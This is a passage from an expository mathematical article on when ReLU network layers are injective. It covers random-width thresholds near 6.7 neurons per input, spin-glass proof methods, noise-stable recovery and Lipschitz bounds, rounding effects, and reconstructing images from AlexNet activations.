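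Yet this layer almost certainly has collisions, because someone who knows the weights can look for a direction in which unusually few neurons are active. Consider only the first 1,900 neurons. Their boundaries are hyperplanes through the origin, and k such hyperplanes in general position cut n-dimensional space into

2[C(k−1, 0) + C(k−1, 1) + … + C(k−1, n−1)]

regions, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Each region has its own pattern of active and inactive neurons. All 2^k patterns are equally likely to occur, because reversing a Gaussian weight vector doesn't change its distribution. The probability that some region has no active neurons at all is therefore the number of regions divided by 2^k, which equals the probability of at most n − 1 heads in k − 1 tosses of a fair coin. For k = 1,900 and n = 1,000, this is about 99%.

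So there is almost certainly a direction in which the first 1,900 neurons are all inactive. This direction doesn't depend on the other 1,600 neurons, so about half of those are active there. That makes about 800 active neurons in total, which is too few.

In a large layer, this method can make almost 2n neurons inactive at once. About half of the remaining m − 2n neurons are active, so fewer than n neurons are active if m < 4n. Xie uses this argument to prove that the threshold is at least four neurons per input coordinate.

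These collisions rarely affect inputs chosen without regard to the weights, because n positive outputs are enough to determine an input. So although the layer with 3,500 neurons is not injective, a randomly drawn input can almost certainly be recovered from its output.

Puthawala and colleagues demonstrated the difference with MNIST images of handwritten digits. Lei and colleagues had earlier shown that a Gaussian layer with 2.1n neurons can be inverted around a fixed input with high probability. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so 2.1n is about 1,646 neurons. An image chosen before the weights are drawn activates about 823 of them, give or take 20, so it has roughly a 97% chance of activating at least the 784 that recovery requires.

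To find an input that can't be recovered from the layer's output, the researchers scaled each weight vector to length 1, averaged them, and negated the average. Only about 400 neurons are active for this input. They then blended it with images of two digits in varying proportions. Some of the blends activated fewer than 784 neurons, so infinitely many nearby images gave the same output. The researchers also tried to reconstruct three of the images from outputs with added noise. The reconstructions were worse for the images with too few active neurons, even when the researchers kept the best of ten attempts.

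### Early bounds and a wrong prediction

The reversed average also gave the first lower bound on the width. In a large layer with q neurons per input coordinate, the share of neurons active in that direction is the probability that a standard normal number exceeds 1/√q. Fewer than n neurons are therefore active when q is below about 3.4, and Puthawala and colleagues state the bound as 3.3. At q = 3.5 and n = 1,000, about 1,040 neurons are active in that direction, slightly too many to prove a collision.

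If fewer than n neurons are active in some direction, then at least one set of m − n + 1 neurons is entirely inactive there. The coin-toss formula gives the probability that a given set of this size is entirely inactive in some direction. Multiplying that probability by the number of such sets gives an upper bound on the probability of a collision, and this bound tends to zero when q is at least 10.5.

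Paleka and Clum later lowered the bound from 10.5 to 9.091. Calculating the average number of regions with fewer than n active neurons gives the same figure, because this average tends to zero above about 9.09. But such an average can be misleading, because a few exceptional layers with huge numbers of these regions can keep it high even when almost every layer has none.

The same problem probably explains why a more refined calculation failed. Clum, Paleka, Bandeira and Mixon studied the set of directions with too few active neurons, which is empty exactly when the layer is injective. They calculated the average of this set's *Euler characteristic*, which is roughly the number of separate pieces, corrected for holes, and is zero for an empty set. They conjectured that layers become injective at the ratio where the average changes from growing exponentially to vanishing. A non-rigorous calculation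 put this ratio at about 8.34.

Maillard and colleagues refuted this by proving that 7.65 neurons per input coordinate are enough. Between 7.65 and 8.34, the set is almost always empty, yet its average Euler characteristic is exponentially large. They suggest that very rare layers cause this large average. For example, if one layer in a million had an Euler characteristic of a billion and the rest had zero, the average would be 1,000.

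### Why 7.65n neurons are enough

The vectors Wx, for all inputs x, form a randomly oriented n-dimensional subspace of m-dimensional space. The layer is injective exactly when every nonzero vector in this subspace has at least n positive entries.

One of the two proofs by Maillard and colleagues uses Gordon's "escape through a mesh" theorem, which gives a condition for a random subspace to miss a given set. Here the condition depends on the distance from a list of m independent standard normal numbers to the nearest list with fewer than n positive entries. If the squared distance typically exceeds n by some fixed proportion, a random n-dimensional subspace almost certainly contains no list with fewer than n positive entries, except the list of all zeros.

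With n = 1,000 and m = 8,000, about 4,000 of the numbers are positive. The smallest change that leaves fewer than 1,000 positive is to keep the largest ones and set the other 3,000 or so to zero. The squared distance is the sum of the squares of those 3,000 numbers, about 1,106. This is more than 1,000, so the layer is almost certainly injective. With 7,000 neurons, the sum is only about 814, and the theorem does not determine whether the layer is injective. The sum reaches 1,000 at about 7,648 neurons.

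Comparisons of this kind are often exact for convex sets. But the lists with fewer than n positive entries don't form a convex set, because the average of two such lists can have more positive entries than either. A random layer can therefore be injective even when Gordon's theorem doesn't show it.

### A problem from physics

Finding the worst direction resembles finding the lowest possible energy of a *spin glass*, a system of many randomly interacting parts. Physicists have studied that problem since the 1970s. Maillard and colleagues noticed that a random ReLU layer corresponds to a known model of this type, the *spherical perceptron*. Its states are the directions u, and its energy is the number of active neurons H(u).

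The true minimum is hard to calculate directly, so physicists start with a *soft minimum*:

−(1/β) log(average of e^(−βH(u)) over all directions u).

When β is large, directions with few active neurons dominate the average. Suppose there were just three directions, with 3, 5 and 10 active neurons. The soft minimum would be 3.97 at β = 1, 3.22 at β = 5 and 3.02 at β = 50, decreasing toward the true minimum of 3.

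To calculate the soft minimum for a large random layer, we have to account for how similar directions are to each other. When two directions are 45° apart, only about a quarter of the neurons are active for one and inactive for the other, so if one direction has few active neurons, the other probably has fewer than usual too. The *overlap* of two directions is the inner product of their unit vectors, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

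We draw two directions at random, with the probability of each direction u proportional to e^(−βH(u)) so that low counts are favoured. The simplest assumption is that all such pairs have nearly the same overlap. For large β, this gives 7.65, as Gordon's theorem does. A better assumption is that the directions form clusters, with one overlap inside a cluster and a smaller one between clusters. These clusters can belong to larger clusters, and so on. Parisi introduced this hierarchy for spin glasses around 1980.

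Maillard and colleagues allowed any number of levels and predicted a threshold between 6.6979 and 6.6982. They derived it with the *replica method*, which calculates the average of the r-th power of a random quantity for whole numbers r and then extends the formula to r near zero. This extension is not guaranteed to be unique, so the result was a conjecture.

Stojnic (2024), in *Injectivity capacity of ReLU gates*, used increasingly fine comparisons of random Gaussian systems to reach similar estimates of 7.4486, 6.7157 and 6.7004. According to Xie, the comparison behind the first estimate gives a sufficient condition for injectivity, but the other two relied on assumptions that Stojnic had not shown to hold for this problem.

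### Xie's theorem

Xie proved that the physicists' formula is correct. For a fixed ratio q, let n grow. The smallest number of active neurons in any direction, divided by n, then approaches a number e(q) that no longer depends on the random weights. There is exactly one ratio q* with e(q*) = 1. **Below q*, the probability that the layer is injective tends to zero, and above q* it tends to one.**

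The formula for e(q) involves finding the best family tree of overlaps, and any tree one tries gives an upper bound on q*. With no clusters, the bound is

q* ≤ (1 + 1/s) / E[min(G₊²/s, 1)],

where s is any positive number, G is a standard normal number, G₊ is G if it is positive and zero otherwise, and E denotes the average. For s = 1 the bound is 7.75, and for s = 2 it is 8.08. The best choice, s ≈ 1.26, gives 7.65. More levels improve the bound, as Xie found numerically.

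| Levels of clustering | Upper bound on q* |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7.6477 |
| 1 | 6.7157 |
| 2 | 6.7004 |
| 4 | 6.6987 |
| 8 | 6.6981 |
| 16 | 6.6981 |

The first level makes by far the largest difference. In its best tree, two sampled directions are either almost identical or about 39° apart. The bounds for one and two levels agree with Stojnic's last two estimates, so the theorem also supports those estimates as upper bounds, apart from numerical error.

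Xie also checked one tree with exact fractions, because a computer calculation with small rounding errors is not a proof, and found that e(7) is greater than 1.06. In a large random layer with 7n neurons, every direction therefore has at least 1.06n active neurons, and q* is below 7.

### How the proof works

The minimum count hardly varies from one random layer to another. Replacing one neuron changes it by at most one, so a standard inequality limits how far it is likely to be from its average. With 1,000 inputs and 7,000 neurons, the minimum is within 150 of its average with probability above 99%. It is therefore enough to find the average minimum, and Xie starts by finding the soft minimum.

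The proof shows that the soft minimum can't exceed the formula's value by comparing layers with slightly different numbers of inputs. Restricting a layer with n + M inputs to a random n-dimensional subspace gives another Gaussian layer with n inputs. The proof tracks how the logarithm in the soft minimum changes with each added input. A small random disturbance, too weak to affect the limit, makes the overlaps form a tree-like hierarchy, and the formula then bounds the change.

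The proof of the opposite inequality gradually turns the real layer into an artificial one, built from a chosen tree, whose soft minimum can be calculated exactly. The argument works only if the total error from this change has the right sign. Showing this was the hardest part, because a neuron's contribution jumps from zero to one when it becomes active, and methods developed for other spin glasses don't handle such jumps. Xie adds adjustable random terms to the layer and tunes them so that the part of the error with an unknown sign disappears in the limit.

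The proof must then show that the soft minimum is close to the true one. In the example with three directions, the soft minimum was too high by about (log 3)/β for large β, because the best direction made up a third of all directions. On a sphere, the best directions might occupy so small an area that they barely affect the soft minimum. Xie rules this out by showing that directions with almost the minimum count fill at least a fraction e^(−Cn) of the sphere, for some constant C. The resulting error, divided by n, is at most about C/β, which approaches zero as β grows.

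Finally, e(q) can equal 1 at only one ratio, q*. Because e is convex and e(0) = 0, its graph between 0 and q* lies on or below the straight line from (0, 0) to (q*, 1), so e(q) is less than 1 before q*. Convexity also makes e(q) greater than 1 after q*.

### What remains open

The theorem doesn't cover a ratio of exactly q*, where the probability might tend to zero, one or something in between, or not converge at all. It also leaves a wide gap between the proved bounds of 4 and 7. Upper bounds are easier to obtain because they require only one good tree, whereas a lower bound requires showing that no tree does better. Maillard and colleagues derived a lower bound of about 5.32 from a simpler part of the physics, but that derivation isn't rigorous either.

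Xie doesn't prove that low-count directions cluster the way the best tree suggests. The physicists' theory also predicts this clustering, but the threshold doesn't depend on it.

The theorem also assumes Gaussian weights. Maillard and colleagues argue that the soft minimum has the same limit for other independent weights with mean zero, equal variance and bounded third moments. Training makes weights depend on the data and on one another, so the number 6.7 applies only to an untrained layer.

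### Small layers

For layers with few inputs, the transition is gradual and can occur at much lower ratios. With two inputs and m ≥ 4 random neurons, the exact probability of injectivity is

1 − m(m − 2)/2^(m−1).

The derivation starts by sorting the m neurons' boundary lines by angle. Each weight vector is equally likely to point to either side of its line, so there are 2^m equally likely patterns. In 2m(m − 2) of them, some region has fewer than two active neurons.

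| Neurons | Neurons per input | Probability of injectivity |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 6% |
| 7 | 3.5 | 45% |
| 8 | 4 | 63% |
| 10 | 5 | 84% |
| 13 | 6.5 | 97% |

Haider and colleagues tested random layers with 2 to 30 inputs and up to 150 neurons. They compared each neuron's threshold with the bound estimated from 500,000 samples, using the small correction they had chosen by experiment. With thresholds of zero, they saw a clear transition at about 6.7 neurons per input.

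This is weak support for the predicted value. For a layer with 30 inputs and 120 neurons, the chance that a random input activates fewer than 30 neurons is about six in a billion, so half a million samples would almost certainly miss such an input even if one existed. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the correction.

### Random biases

In the same tests, Haider and colleagues also drew the thresholds from a normal distribution with mean zero. At a variance of 0.1 the sharp transition blurred, and at a variance of 1 it blurred further. They concluded that how a designer initialises the biases strongly affects injectivity, and noted in 2024 that no theory existed for random layers with nonzero biases.

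The blurring may come partly from the test. The plots show the share of neurons whose thresholds are below their estimated bounds, and a layer passes only if every neuron meets its bound. At a variance of 1, about 16% of thresholds are greater than 1. If the weight vectors have length 1, those neurons are never active on the unit ball, so they can't cause a collision, but they can still make the layer fail the test.

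For Gaussian thresholds on the whole space, the answer follows from the theorem by Xie: the threshold ratio is still q*. Below q*, random thresholds can't help, because weights that are injective on the whole space with some thresholds are also injective with zero thresholds. Above q*, write each threshold as σg_i, where g_i is a standard normal number, and treat g_i as an extra weight. Then

⟨x, w_i⟩ − σg_i = ⟨(x, −σ), (w_i, g_i)⟩,

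so the layer behaves like one with n + 1 inputs and zero thresholds. One extra input makes no difference to the ratio when n is large. With high probability, at least n + 1 neurons are therefore active at every input (x, −σ), which is more than enough.

On a ball, by contrast, random thresholds can greatly reduce the number of neurons a layer needs. In a layer with n = 1,000 inputs and m = 3,000 neurons, with random weight vectors of length 1 and random thresholds of variance 1, about 1,204 neurons have thresholds below −0.25. An input can make one of these neurons inactive only if its inner product with the neuron's weight vector is below −0.25, so that the square is greater than 0.0625. For any input in the unit ball, the squares of its inner products with all the random weight vectors add up to at most about (1 + √3)² ≈ 7.5. No input can therefore make more than about 120 of these neurons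 inactive, so at least about 1,084 stay active.

This layer is almost certainly injective on the unit ball, although the same weights with zero thresholds would have collisions there. As n grows, the argument works for any fixed ratio above 2, but a ratio below 2 is too small because only about half of the neurons are active at the zero input.

The required ratio, however, depends on the ball's radius. Rescaling each input coordinate to variance one gives a typical input length √n instead of 1. The inner products are then much larger relative to the thresholds, and the required ratio on a ball of that radius lies between 2 and q*.

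## Recovering the input when the output is noisy

When the spanning condition holds and the output y is exact, each neuron with a positive output gives an equation ⟨x, w_i⟩ = y_i + α_i, and solving these equations recovers the input.

For example, the three-neuron layer with a common threshold of −1/2 maps (0.3, 0.4) to about (0.900, 0.040, 0.560). Neurons 1 and 3 give s_1 = 0.900 − 0.5 = 0.400 and s_3 = 0.560 − 0.5 = 0.060, where s_i is again ⟨x, w_i⟩. The second coordinate of the input is s_1 and the first is (s_1 + 2s_3)/√3, so we can recover (0.3, 0.4) from these two neurons.

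Neuron 2 is active too. Its output is superfluous if the other two are exact, but it helps if all three contain errors. Least squares, which looks for the input that fits all three equations as closely as possible, gives

x = ⅔(s_1 w_1 + s_2 w_2 + s_3 w_3).

Suppose every output has an independent random error with variance v. The average squared error of the recovered input is then 8v/3 with neurons 1 and 3 alone, and 4v/3 with all three.

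### Why one inverse is not enough

Any two neurons of this layer determine the input, but each pair has its own formula.

| Neurons used | x_1 | x_2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | −(s_1 + 2s_2)/√3 | s_1 |
| 1 and 3 | (s_1 + 2s_3)/√3 | s_1 |
| 2 and 3 | (s_3 − s_2)/√3 | −(s_2 + s_3) |

A formula fails when one of its neurons is inactive. For example, the input (−0.8, 0.6) gives the output (1.1, 0.893, 0), so neuron 3 is inactive. The formula for neurons 1 and 2 returns the correct input, but the formula for neurons 1 and 3 uses −0.5 for s_3 instead of the true value, −0.993, and returns −0.23 for the first coordinate instead of −0.8.

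No single matrix and constant shift can replace the three formulas. Suppose one did, and the input crossed the line where neuron 3 becomes inactive while neurons 1 and 2 stay active. The third output varies with the input on one side of the line and is zero on the other, so the formula can recover the input on both sides only if it gives the third output zero weight. The same argument applies to the other two neurons, so the formula would have to give every output zero weight and could not recover the input.

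Layers built from opposite pairs with zero thresholds are an exception, because rescaling each pair's outputs and subtracting one from the other works for every input.

For other layers, a finite set of inverses is enough, because there are only finitely many sets of active neurons. Haider and colleagues write each inverse as

x = Σ_{i in J} (y_i + α_i) u_i,

where J is a set of neurons whose weight vectors span the input space. The vectors u_i, called a *dual frame*, depend only on the weights in J, so a program can compute them in advance, as with the facet matrices in polytope bias estimation. The formula is correct at every input where all the neurons in J are active. In a large layer there may be too many such sets to store, and it is then easier to solve a least-squares problem for each output as it arrives.

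### The frame algorithm

Solving a large linear system exactly can be expensive. Duffin and Schaeffer's 1952 paper on frames also contained an iterative method, the *frame algorithm*, which starts from the guess z_0 = 0 and repeatedly corrects it:

z_{k+1} = z_k + η Σ (⟨x, w_i⟩ − ⟨z_k, w_i⟩) w_i.

For a ReLU layer, the sum runs over the neurons active at x, whose inner products with x are known. The step size η has to be below 2/B, where B is the upper frame bound. Each step multiplies the error in any direction by a factor between 1 − ηB and 1 − ηA, where A is the lower frame bound. If ηB exceeds 2, then 1 − ηB is below −1 and the error can grow.

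Haider and colleagues misprint the limit as B/2 in their 2024 paper. The four-neuron layer from the first section has A = B = 3, so B/2 would allow a step of 1. If all four neurons are active, that step doubles the error at each iteration. The same misprint appears in a theorem in *Declipping and the recovery of vectors from saturated measurements* (2024), by Alharbi, Freeman and colleagues, although the limit is correct in the text just before the theorem.

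Alharbi and colleagues also found a way to use measurements that a sensor has cut off, and Haider and colleagues adapted it to ReLU. If a neuron is inactive, we know that ⟨x, w_i⟩ is below α_i. If the current guess z_k violates this inequality, the algorithm adds the correction η(α_i − ⟨z_k, w_i⟩)w_i, which moves the guess towards satisfying it. Otherwise, the algorithm adds no correction for that neuron.

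Suppose the three-neuron layer again receives the input (−0.8, 0.6), and the step size is 2/3, the best choice when all three neurons are active. After one step, the error is 0.66 without the inequality from neuron 3 and 0.33 with it. From then on the guess satisfies the inequality, and both versions reduce the error by a third per step, so the error with the inequality stays about half as large. After ten steps, the error is 0.017 without the inequality and 0.009 with it.

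Alharbi and colleagues saw a similar pattern in tests with 30 random measurement vectors in ten dimensions, with 1,000 trials at each of four cut-off levels. Using the inequalities reduced the average error at every level, and much of the gain came in the first few steps. But their proof that the inequalities help assumes a step size based on the full frame. In the example, a step of 1, which suits neurons 1 and 2, halves the error each time without using neuron 3, reducing it to 0.001 after ten steps, but the program has to calculate frame bounds for whichever neurons are active.

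### How an injective layer can amplify noise

Noise can come from rounding or faulty transmission, or someone may add it on purpose to protect privacy. Injectivity alone does not limit the error that noise causes in the recovered input.

A layer with two neurons can have weight vectors of length 1 that are only 5° apart, such as (1, 0) and (0.996, 0.087). If both thresholds are −1, both neurons are active throughout the unit disc, so the layer is injective there, but their outputs are nearly the same. When the input moves a distance d at right angles to the line midway between the two vectors, one output rises by 0.044d and the other falls by the same amount, so the layer's output moves by only 0.062d.

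The number 0.062 is the *smallest singular value* of the weight matrix, the least factor by which the matrix stretches any vector. For two weight vectors of length 1 at an angle θ, it is √(1 − cos θ). The inverse of 0.062 is about 16, so noise of length 0.01 can shift the recovered input by up to 0.16. The frame algorithm also converges slowly, because even with the best step size each step may remove only 0.4% of the error.

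### Bounds on the amplification

Different inputs can activate different sets of neurons in a layer. Let σ be the smallest singular value of the weight matrices for all the sets that are active somewhere in the domain. Then σ² is the smallest of their lower frame bounds. The inverse of the layer's lower Lipschitz constant c limits how much recovery can amplify noise. This constant can't exceed σ, because the layer is affine in the region where the set that gives σ is active.

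According to Freeman and Haider, researchers initially conjectured that c always equals σ. Puthawala and colleagues found a counterexample, and the layer (ReLU(t), ReLU(−t)) is another. One neuron is active on each side of zero, so σ = 1. But the inputs 1 and −1 are 2 apart, while their outputs, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are only √2 apart. Here σ overestimates c because it accounts only for differences between inputs with the same active neurons. If a neuron is active at only one of two inputs, its output reflects only part of the difference between them.

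Puthawala and colleagues proved that an injective layer with m neurons and zero thresholds satisfies

c ≥ σ/√(2m)

on the whole space. Their argument follows the straight segment from one input to the other. The neurons' boundaries cut the segment into at most m + 1 pieces, and on each piece the output changes by at least σ times the length of the piece. No neuron's output rises on one piece and falls on another, so the changes don't cancel. The squared distance between the two outputs is therefore at least σ² times the sum of the squared lengths of the pieces. That sum is smallest when all the pieces are equally long, which is where the dependence on m comes from.

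This guarantee becomes weak for wide layers. With 1,000 neurons and σ = 1, it allows recovery to amplify noise up to 45 times. In a 2024 master's thesis, *Refining the Inverse Lipschitz Constant for Injective ReLU Networks*, Rausch reported numerical experiments in which the bound was much looser than necessary. Freeman and Haider credit the thesis with the conjecture that the m in the formula could be replaced by 2. Also in 2024, Haider and colleagues listed as open questions whether a constant could replace m and whether the bound also held for nonzero thresholds.

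Freeman and Haider answered both questions in February 2025. **For any layer that is injective on the whole space, whatever its thresholds, σ/2 ≤ c ≤ σ.** Recovery can therefore at most double the noise in the example with 1,000 neurons.

Their proof looks at a single point of the segment, the midpoint z of the two inputs x and y. Take any neuron that is active at z. If it is active at both x and y, its output changes by the full |⟨x − y, w_i⟩|. Otherwise it is active at one of them, say x, and its output changes by ⟨x, w_i⟩ − α_i. Since the neuron is active at z, α_i is at most ⟨z, w_i⟩, so the change is at least

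⟨x, w_i⟩ − ⟨z, w_i⟩ = ½⟨x − y, w_i⟩.

Each neuron active at the midpoint therefore registers at least half of its inner product with x − y. Squaring and adding gives

‖f(x) − f(y)‖² ≥ ¼ A(z) ‖x − y‖²,

where A(z) is the lower frame bound of the weight vectors active at z. Since A(z) is at least σ², c is at least σ/2. This is a quantitative version of the argument that the spanning condition rules out collisions, and like that argument it works on any convex domain.

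For the three-neuron layer on the unit disc, σ is 0.707, the value for two vectors 120° apart, so c lies between 0.354 and 0.707. Its exact value is √(3/8), or about 0.612. If all three neurons are active at the midpoint, then A(z) = 3/2 and the inequality gives c² ≥ 3/8. Checking the remaining pairs of inputs shows that they are no worse. For pairs on the edge of the disc, on either side of w_1, the ratio of output distance to input distance can be arbitrarily close to √(3/8). For example, (0.05, 0.9987) and (−0.05, 0.9987) are 0.1 apart, and their outputs are 0.062 apart. Recovery from this layer therefore amplifies noise by a factor of at most 1.63.

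Freeman and Haider don't know whether the factor 1/2 is the best possible. Layers made of a frame and its negatives have c = σ/√2, so the best factor that holds for all layers is between 1/2 and 1/√2. Freeman and Haider take the experiments in Rausch's thesis as strong evidence that it is 1/2.

Two months later, Xia and Zhou showed that very wide random layers have a ratio of upper to lower Lipschitz constant close to the minimum of √2. A layer with Gaussian weights, zero thresholds and enough neurons per input coordinate multiplies squared distances by a factor between about m/4 and m/2. The lower value occurs for opposite inputs x and −x, which have no active neurons in common.

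The theorem doesn't specify how many neurons are enough. The 6.7 neurons per input coordinate that make a random layer injective are probably too few, because just above that ratio some inputs activate barely more than n neurons, and a random linear system with about as many equations as unknowns is usually very sensitive to noise.

### Clipped measurements and lost signs

Engineers face a similar problem when a signal exceeds a sensor's range. An overloaded microphone records every value above some level λ as λ and every value below −λ as −λ. Alharbi and colleagues proved that clipped measurements determine every input in a ball if and only if, for each input, the vectors of its unclipped measurements span the space. This is the spanning condition with "unclipped" in place of "active". The domain has to be bounded because an input with a large enough norm could clip almost every measurement.

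The midpoint argument carries over too. On the unit ball, Freeman and Haider obtain

min(σ/2, λ) ≤ c ≤ σ,

where σ now refers to the unclipped vectors. The extra λ covers measurements that clip at opposite ends for two inputs. Such a measurement differs by 2λ, and the inputs are at most 2 apart. The bound also settled a question that Alharbi and colleagues had left open. Every frame has a lowest clipping level at which recovery is possible, and they could prove that recovery was stable above that level but not at it. Since the new bound requires only injectivity, recovery is stable at the lowest level as well.

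For the three weight vectors in the plane, this level is 0.866. Good vectors are hard to construct by hand for larger problems, but *On sharp stable recovery from clipped and folded measurements* (2025) notes that random vectors work with high probability if their number is a large enough multiple of n and λ is above a fixed constant.

In phase retrieval, the measurements keep their size but lose their sign, so x and −x always give the same result. We can recover the input up to sign exactly when every way of dividing the measurement vectors into two groups leaves at least one group that spans the space. Almost any 2n − 1 vectors satisfy this condition. The three vectors in the plane do, so |s_1|, |s_2| and |s_3| determine every input up to sign. A ReLU layer with the same vectors can't do this, because it discards the size of the negative values along with their sign.

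Bandeira and colleagues proved a matching stability bound for phase retrieval in 2014. Each pair of inputs splits the vectors into two groups, according to whether their inner products with the two inputs have the same sign or opposite signs. Each group has a lower frame bound, and A is the smallest value, over all pairs, of the larger of these two bounds. The lower Lipschitz constant is then between √A and √(2A). The number of measurements doesn't appear in this bound either.

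### Deciding which neurons are active

These bounds describe the layer, but a poorly designed decoder can make much larger errors. Suppose noise changes the output of the three-neuron layer from (1.1, 0.893, 0) to (1.1, 0.893, 0.01). A decoder that treats every positive entry as coming from an active neuron computes s_3 = −0.49. Least squares over all three neurons then returns (−0.51, 0.43) instead of the true input (−0.8, 0.6), so an error of 0.01 in the output causes an error of 0.34 in the recovered input.

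Lei, Jalal and colleagues (2019), in *Inverting Deep Generative models, One layer at a time*, avoid this by taking the size of the noise into account. Suppose no entry of the output is off by more than ε. A neuron whose entry exceeds ε must be active, so its inner product satisfies

y_i + α_i − ε ≤ ⟨x, w_i⟩ ≤ y_i + α_i + ε.

For the other neurons, only the upper limit is certain. A linear program can then find an input that satisfies all the inequalities. If ε is unknown, the decoder starts with a small value and increases it until a solution exists. Lei and colleagues leave out thresholds in this part of the paper, but adding them changes nothing else.

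The lower Lipschitz constant c bounds the error in the recovered input. If two inputs in the domain both satisfy the inequalities, their outputs differ by at most 2ε in each of the m entries, so the inputs are at most 2ε√m/c apart. For the three-neuron layer with ε = 0.01, this bound is 0.057, a sixth of the careless decoder's error.

Lei and colleagues extend the method to deeper networks by inverting one layer at a time, starting from the output. For random layers with at least five times as many neurons as inputs, they prove that the error after d layers is at most (2/k)^d times ε, where k is a constant no greater than 2. This bound can grow exponentially with depth, and it holds only if the noise is small enough for many neurons to stand out from it. If noise makes an inactive neuron look active, the linear program may have no solution, and allowing for a larger ε makes the answer less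 precise. Lei and colleagues therefore propose another version that keeps only the upper limits and favours inputs with large inner products where the output is large.

Latent-Pursuit, an algorithm from *When and How Can Deep Generative Models be Inverted?* (2020), also requires the input to any layer that follows a ReLU layer to be non-negative.

### What rounding does

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so even an injective layer can give the same stored output for different inputs. The 16-bit format bfloat16, which is common in neural networks, keeps eight significant binary digits. Between 1 and 2, it can represent only multiples of 1/128.

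Suppose the computer accurately calculates the outputs of the layer with two neurons 5° apart and thresholds of −1, and rounds them only at the end.

| Input | Exact output | Stored output |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, −0.02) | (1.5, 1.4964) | (1.5, 1.5) |
| (0.5, 0.06) | (1.5, 1.5033) | (1.5, 1.5) |

The two inputs are 0.08 apart, about ten times the gap between neighbouring stored values, but no decoder can determine from the stored outputs which input produced them.

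Rounding is noise with a known maximum size, so the bound from the linear program applies here too. If rounding changes each entry by at most ε, inputs more than 2ε√m/c apart always have different stored outputs. With ε = 1/256, this distance is 0.18 for the layer above and 0.022 for the three-neuron layer at a threshold of −1/2.

Very low thresholds never break the spanning condition, but they increase rounding error because they make the outputs larger, and floating-point formats space larger numbers further apart. With thresholds of −100, all neurons of the three-neuron layer are active throughout the disc, and c rises to 1.22. But the outputs are close to 100, where bfloat16 can represent only multiples of 1/2, so the inputs (0.2, 0) and (−0.2, 0) both give the stored output (100, 100, 100). In the standard 32-bit format, only inputs within about 0.00001 of each other can give the same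 stored output.

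## A trained image network: pictures rebuilt from hidden activations

People usually train an image network to recognise what is in a picture, not to have injective layers. Many of its later layers have fewer outputs than the picture has pixel values, so collisions are unavoidable. The set of all inputs that produce a given output is called its *preimage*. An observer could still work out the photograph from a layer's output if the other inputs in the preimage are nearly identical to the photograph, or are lists of numbers that no camera would produce.

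### The inputs behind one output

In *Analysis of Invariance and Robustness via Invertibility of ReLU-Networks*, Behrmann, Dittmer and colleagues (2018) worked out when a preimage is a single point, a bounded set or an unbounded one. The positive outputs determine the input if the weight vectors of their neurons span the input space. Otherwise there are *free directions*, in which the input can move without changing any positive output. The preimage is bounded exactly when moving far enough in any free direction activates an inactive neuron.

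The small layers from earlier sections show all three cases.

| Layer | Output | Inputs that give this output |
|---|---|---|
| Three neurons, thresholds of 0 | (0, 0, 0) | Only (0, 0) |
| Three neurons, thresholds of 0 | (0.866, 0, 0) | The segment from (−1/2, √3/2) to (1/2, √3/2) |
| Four neurons, thresholds of 0, 0, 1 and 0 | (0, 0, 0, 1) | The ray from (0, −1) in the direction (−1, −1) |

The segment ends where moving right activates neuron 3 and where moving left activates neuron 2. The ray continues without end because moving outward along it takes all three inactive neurons further below their thresholds. The output (0, 0, 0) gives no equations, but only the origin produces it, because the boundaries of all three neurons meet there. With k free directions, a single-point preimage of this kind requires at least k + 1 boundaries to pass through one point. Behrmann and colleagues conclude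 that in practice a preimage is a single point only when the positive outputs determine the input.

When the positive outputs don't determine the input, a computer can find out whether the preimage is bounded by solving one linear program.

The researchers applied this test to a network trained on the MNIST digits, which have 784 pixels each. The network's first layer had 3,500 neurons, a size they chose because roughly 784 of them, less than a quarter, were then likely to be active. With random weights and zero thresholds, about half would be active. They assumed that the preimage was a single point when a test image produced at least 784 positive outputs. Between 723 and 784 positive outputs, some preimages were bounded and others unbounded, and below 723 all were unbounded.

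Whether a preimage was bounded made little difference to what an observer could see. The bounded preimages were so small that all the images in one looked the same. The unbounded ones extend to impossible pixel values, and only the part with valid values is relevant to a photograph.

That part can still contain very different pictures. In a network whose first layer had only 100 neurons, Behrmann and colleagues altered an image of a 3 until it looked like a 6, and again until it looked like a 4, without changing the layer's output. The image had 784 pixels and the output gave at most 100 equations, which left at least 684 free directions. Every later layer receives the same numbers for all three images, so the network's final output is also the same.

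They also examined small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, analyzing the affine map that each network computes near each of 50 test images. In the wider network, the largest singular values grew over the first five layers while the small ones shrank, which makes the inverse more sensitive to noise. The sixth layer had far fewer nonzero singular values because it reduced the resolution and ReLU removed some rows of the map's matrix. As a result, more input directions were lost there, but the remaining ones were easier to recover.

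### Searching for a matching image

A preimage can also be explored by looking for images in it. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, started with random noise and adjusted its pixels step by step until its activations resembled those of a photograph x_0. If Φ(x) denotes the activations of the chosen layer, the search minimises

‖Φ(x) − Φ(x_0)‖² / ‖Φ(x_0)‖² + λR(x).

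The search uses the photograph's activations but not the photograph. The term R(x) is a crude description of what natural images look like. It penalises extreme pixel values and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

They tested the method on a close copy of AlexNet, which has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers, where each neuron receives all of the previous layer's outputs. The early layers were almost perfectly invertible. Reconstructions from all the convolutional layers looked like the original photograph, though they became fuzzier with depth. Reconstructions from the fully connected layers showed objects assembled from roughly the right parts, sometimes with several copies in different places.

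The activations of the reconstructions usually differed from the targets by less than 20%, and by only 8.5% at the last layer. Making the smoothness penalty a hundred times weaker reduced the difference at the last layer to 5.3%, but with a very weak penalty the reconstructions barely resembled natural images. Images that look like noise can therefore give almost the same output as a photograph, and the search produces a recognizable picture only because the penalty favours smooth images.

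### Training a decoder

In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) trained a decoder network to turn AlexNet's activations back into images. They ran photographs through AlexNet, gave the decoder the resulting activations, and adjusted the decoder to reduce the squared difference between its output and the original photograph.

With this training objective, the best possible decoder returns the average of all natural images that could have produced the activations, weighted by how common they are. If equally common photographs of a red car and a blue car had the same activations, the decoder would return a purple car. It therefore keeps details sharp where the activations determine them and blurs the rest.

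| AlexNet layer | Numbers in its output | Found by search | Returned by the decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth convolutional | 9,216 | Fuzzy but faithful photograph | Similar photograph without fine detail |
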